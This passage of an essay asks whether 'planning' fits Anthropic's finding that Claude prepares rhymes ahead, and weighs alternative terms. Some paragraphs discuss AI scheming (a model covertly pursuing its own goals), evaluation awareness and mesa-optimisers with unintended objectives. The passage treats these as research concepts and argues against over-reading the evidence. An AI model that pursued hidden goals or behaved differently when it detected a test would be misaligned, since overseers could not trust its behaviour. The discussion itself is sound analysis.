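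There are also reasons to keep the familiar word. One commenter in the thread, cbolton, used to find biological metaphors for language models misleading, but changed their mind after seeing the pathways Anthropic had traced. Avoiding words like "planning" altogether can also mislead readers. Another commenter, kazinator, wrote that when a model has produced 200 tokens of a 500-token response, "it has no idea what the remaining 300 will be". That is a natural conclusion to draw from the phrase "next-word prediction", but it is sometimes false for the end of a rhyming line.

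### What readers infer from "planning"

Perrigo's article shows how quickly readers move beyond the experiment. After describing the couplet, Perrigo asks, "How much further might these models be capable of planning ahead?" The question is sensible, but the couplet doesn't answer it, because "rabbit" is only the seventh word of its line. The evidence supports saying that some models prepare over a line of verse and others over a word or two. It doesn't support saying that a model has a whole essay worked out when it starts to write.

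People might also expect a model that can plan in one task to plan in others, since we assume that someone who can plan a dinner can plan a journey. Parts of the rhyming mechanism look reusable. According to Perrigo, when the researchers suppressed the rhyming feature, Claude ended its line with "jaguar", so it could still find a suitable animal without the rhyme. Olah speculated in the thread that many of the features that build the rest of the line work for any target animal, or even any noun. That would help Claude with other poems but not with stacking blocks. Hanna and Ameisen found planning for "a" and "an" but little for Spanish articles, which suggests that a model can learn to plan for one task without learning to plan for a very similar one.

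The inference to goals is the least justified. When people plan, they usually want something, and would try another way of getting it if the plan failed. The couplet experiments don't show that Claude has an aim that outlasts the line. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, for describing results in language that implies beliefs, preferences and goals. For example, one team found that models could identify whether a transcript came from a test better than chance, and called this "evaluation awareness". A reader who has heard about scheming could easily take "Claude plans ahead" as further evidence of it. Models may well pursue goals over many passes, but evidence for that has to come from their behaviour across those passes.

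### Optimisers and goals in safety theory

Researchers who study AI risk need a definition for another purpose. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) worried that training might produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with an objective its developers didn't intend. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

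The couplet is not evidence of an optimiser by this definition, because nobody has shown that Claude scores the two active candidates against an objective. The recurrent Sokoban network comes closer to meeting the definition, since it extends several routes and eliminates the weaker ones.

habryka and dxu, in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, discuss a less demanding idea. dxu thinks a system represents a goal when it is easier to describe the outcome than to list what has to be true of every path toward it. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need such a representation, because a player can play perfectly by following fixed rules about the current position. In more complex settings, the possible paths become too numerous for rules like these.

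The "rabbit" features seem to meet dxu's condition, since "end with 'rabbit'" is much shorter than a description of all the lines that could end that way. dxu adds that a goal representation in this sense needn't be a goal in the ordinary sense. The mechanism has not been shown to meet Hubinger's condition, so Anthropic's description of the couplet as planning is not enough to support a safety argument that depends on internal search.

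Most of the dialogue is about whether training rewards a model for pursuing distant outcomes. habryka described language models as "1-token reasoners". In the main stage of training, a model predicts each token of a human text from the real tokens before it, so this stage never rewards it for writing an unlikely token that would make later ones easier to get right. For instance, restating a long problem before the wording drops out of its context might help a model, but it won't learn to do this if people don't do it in the training text.

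dxu replied that predicting text well may require looking ahead anyway. The chess program AlphaZero has a network that only rates the next move, but it learned to imitate the results of a search through 800 positions, so dxu expected it to look further than that move internally. Jenner and colleagues' results for Leela, a similar network, support this. dxu also pointed out that a human brain can do only a limited amount of computation in half a second, and that people must get their general reasoning ability from repeating such short steps.

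Both arguments can be right about the couplet. Training can reward a model for preparing "rabbit" at the line break, as it can for other pre-caching. But in this stage of training, the model learns to write "like" because human poets write such words on the way to a rhyme, not because "like" makes its own next predictions easier. The couplet may therefore show that Claude has learned the human practice of writing toward a rhyme, but it doesn't show that Claude would pursue an end of its own by writing something no person would.

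Reinforcement learning can reward that, because it scores the whole response. habryka thought that even a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to restate the problem. habryka also expected longer contexts to make models much more dangerous only if developers trained them on whole sequences in a similar way. The two reached no firm conclusion, and the Claude experiments don't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

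Chalmers recommends that we stop asking "What is X?" and ask what can play the role we want X to play. The role that matters for Hubinger's concern is pursuing an objective in situations unlike those in training, and there is no evidence that the "rabbit" features can play it. Someone who reads a model's written reasoning to check its behaviour is instead concerned with whether the model makes choices that the text doesn't reveal. The couplet is a small example, since the "rabbit" features affect the choice of "like" before Claude has written "rabbit".

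### Other names for it

"Anticipation" doesn't imply search or deliberation, and it suits by-product information such as "New York". But it is too weak for the couplet, because a person can anticipate rain without doing anything about it, whereas the "rabbit" features change the words that come before "rabbit".

"Look-ahead" conveys that something later affects a present choice, which is how Jenner and colleagues use it for chess. But programmers associate it with examining positions in a game tree, so cgdl could object to it for the same reason as before. General readers might also think the model is reading text that already exists.

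Hanna and Ameisen's term "latent planning" works well among researchers because it has a strict definition and makes clear that the planning is not written out. But "latent" only specifies where the planning takes place. lsy's readers would still see the word "planning", and some might think "latent" means that the model is hiding something.

The commenter jaehong747 preferred to say that the model maintains several candidate words. In reply, vessenes said the difference between this and planning was close to a matter of semantics. The difference is slightly more than semantic, because a model could keep several candidates active without those candidates affecting the rest of the line.

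No short term describes the whole mechanism, so writers with room for a sentence should use one. Anthropic could have written that Claude has possible rhymes active before it starts the line, and that these influence the words leading up to the rhyme. In a headline, "Claude prepares its rhymes in advance" would be about as short as "Claude plans ahead" and would also indicate how far ahead.
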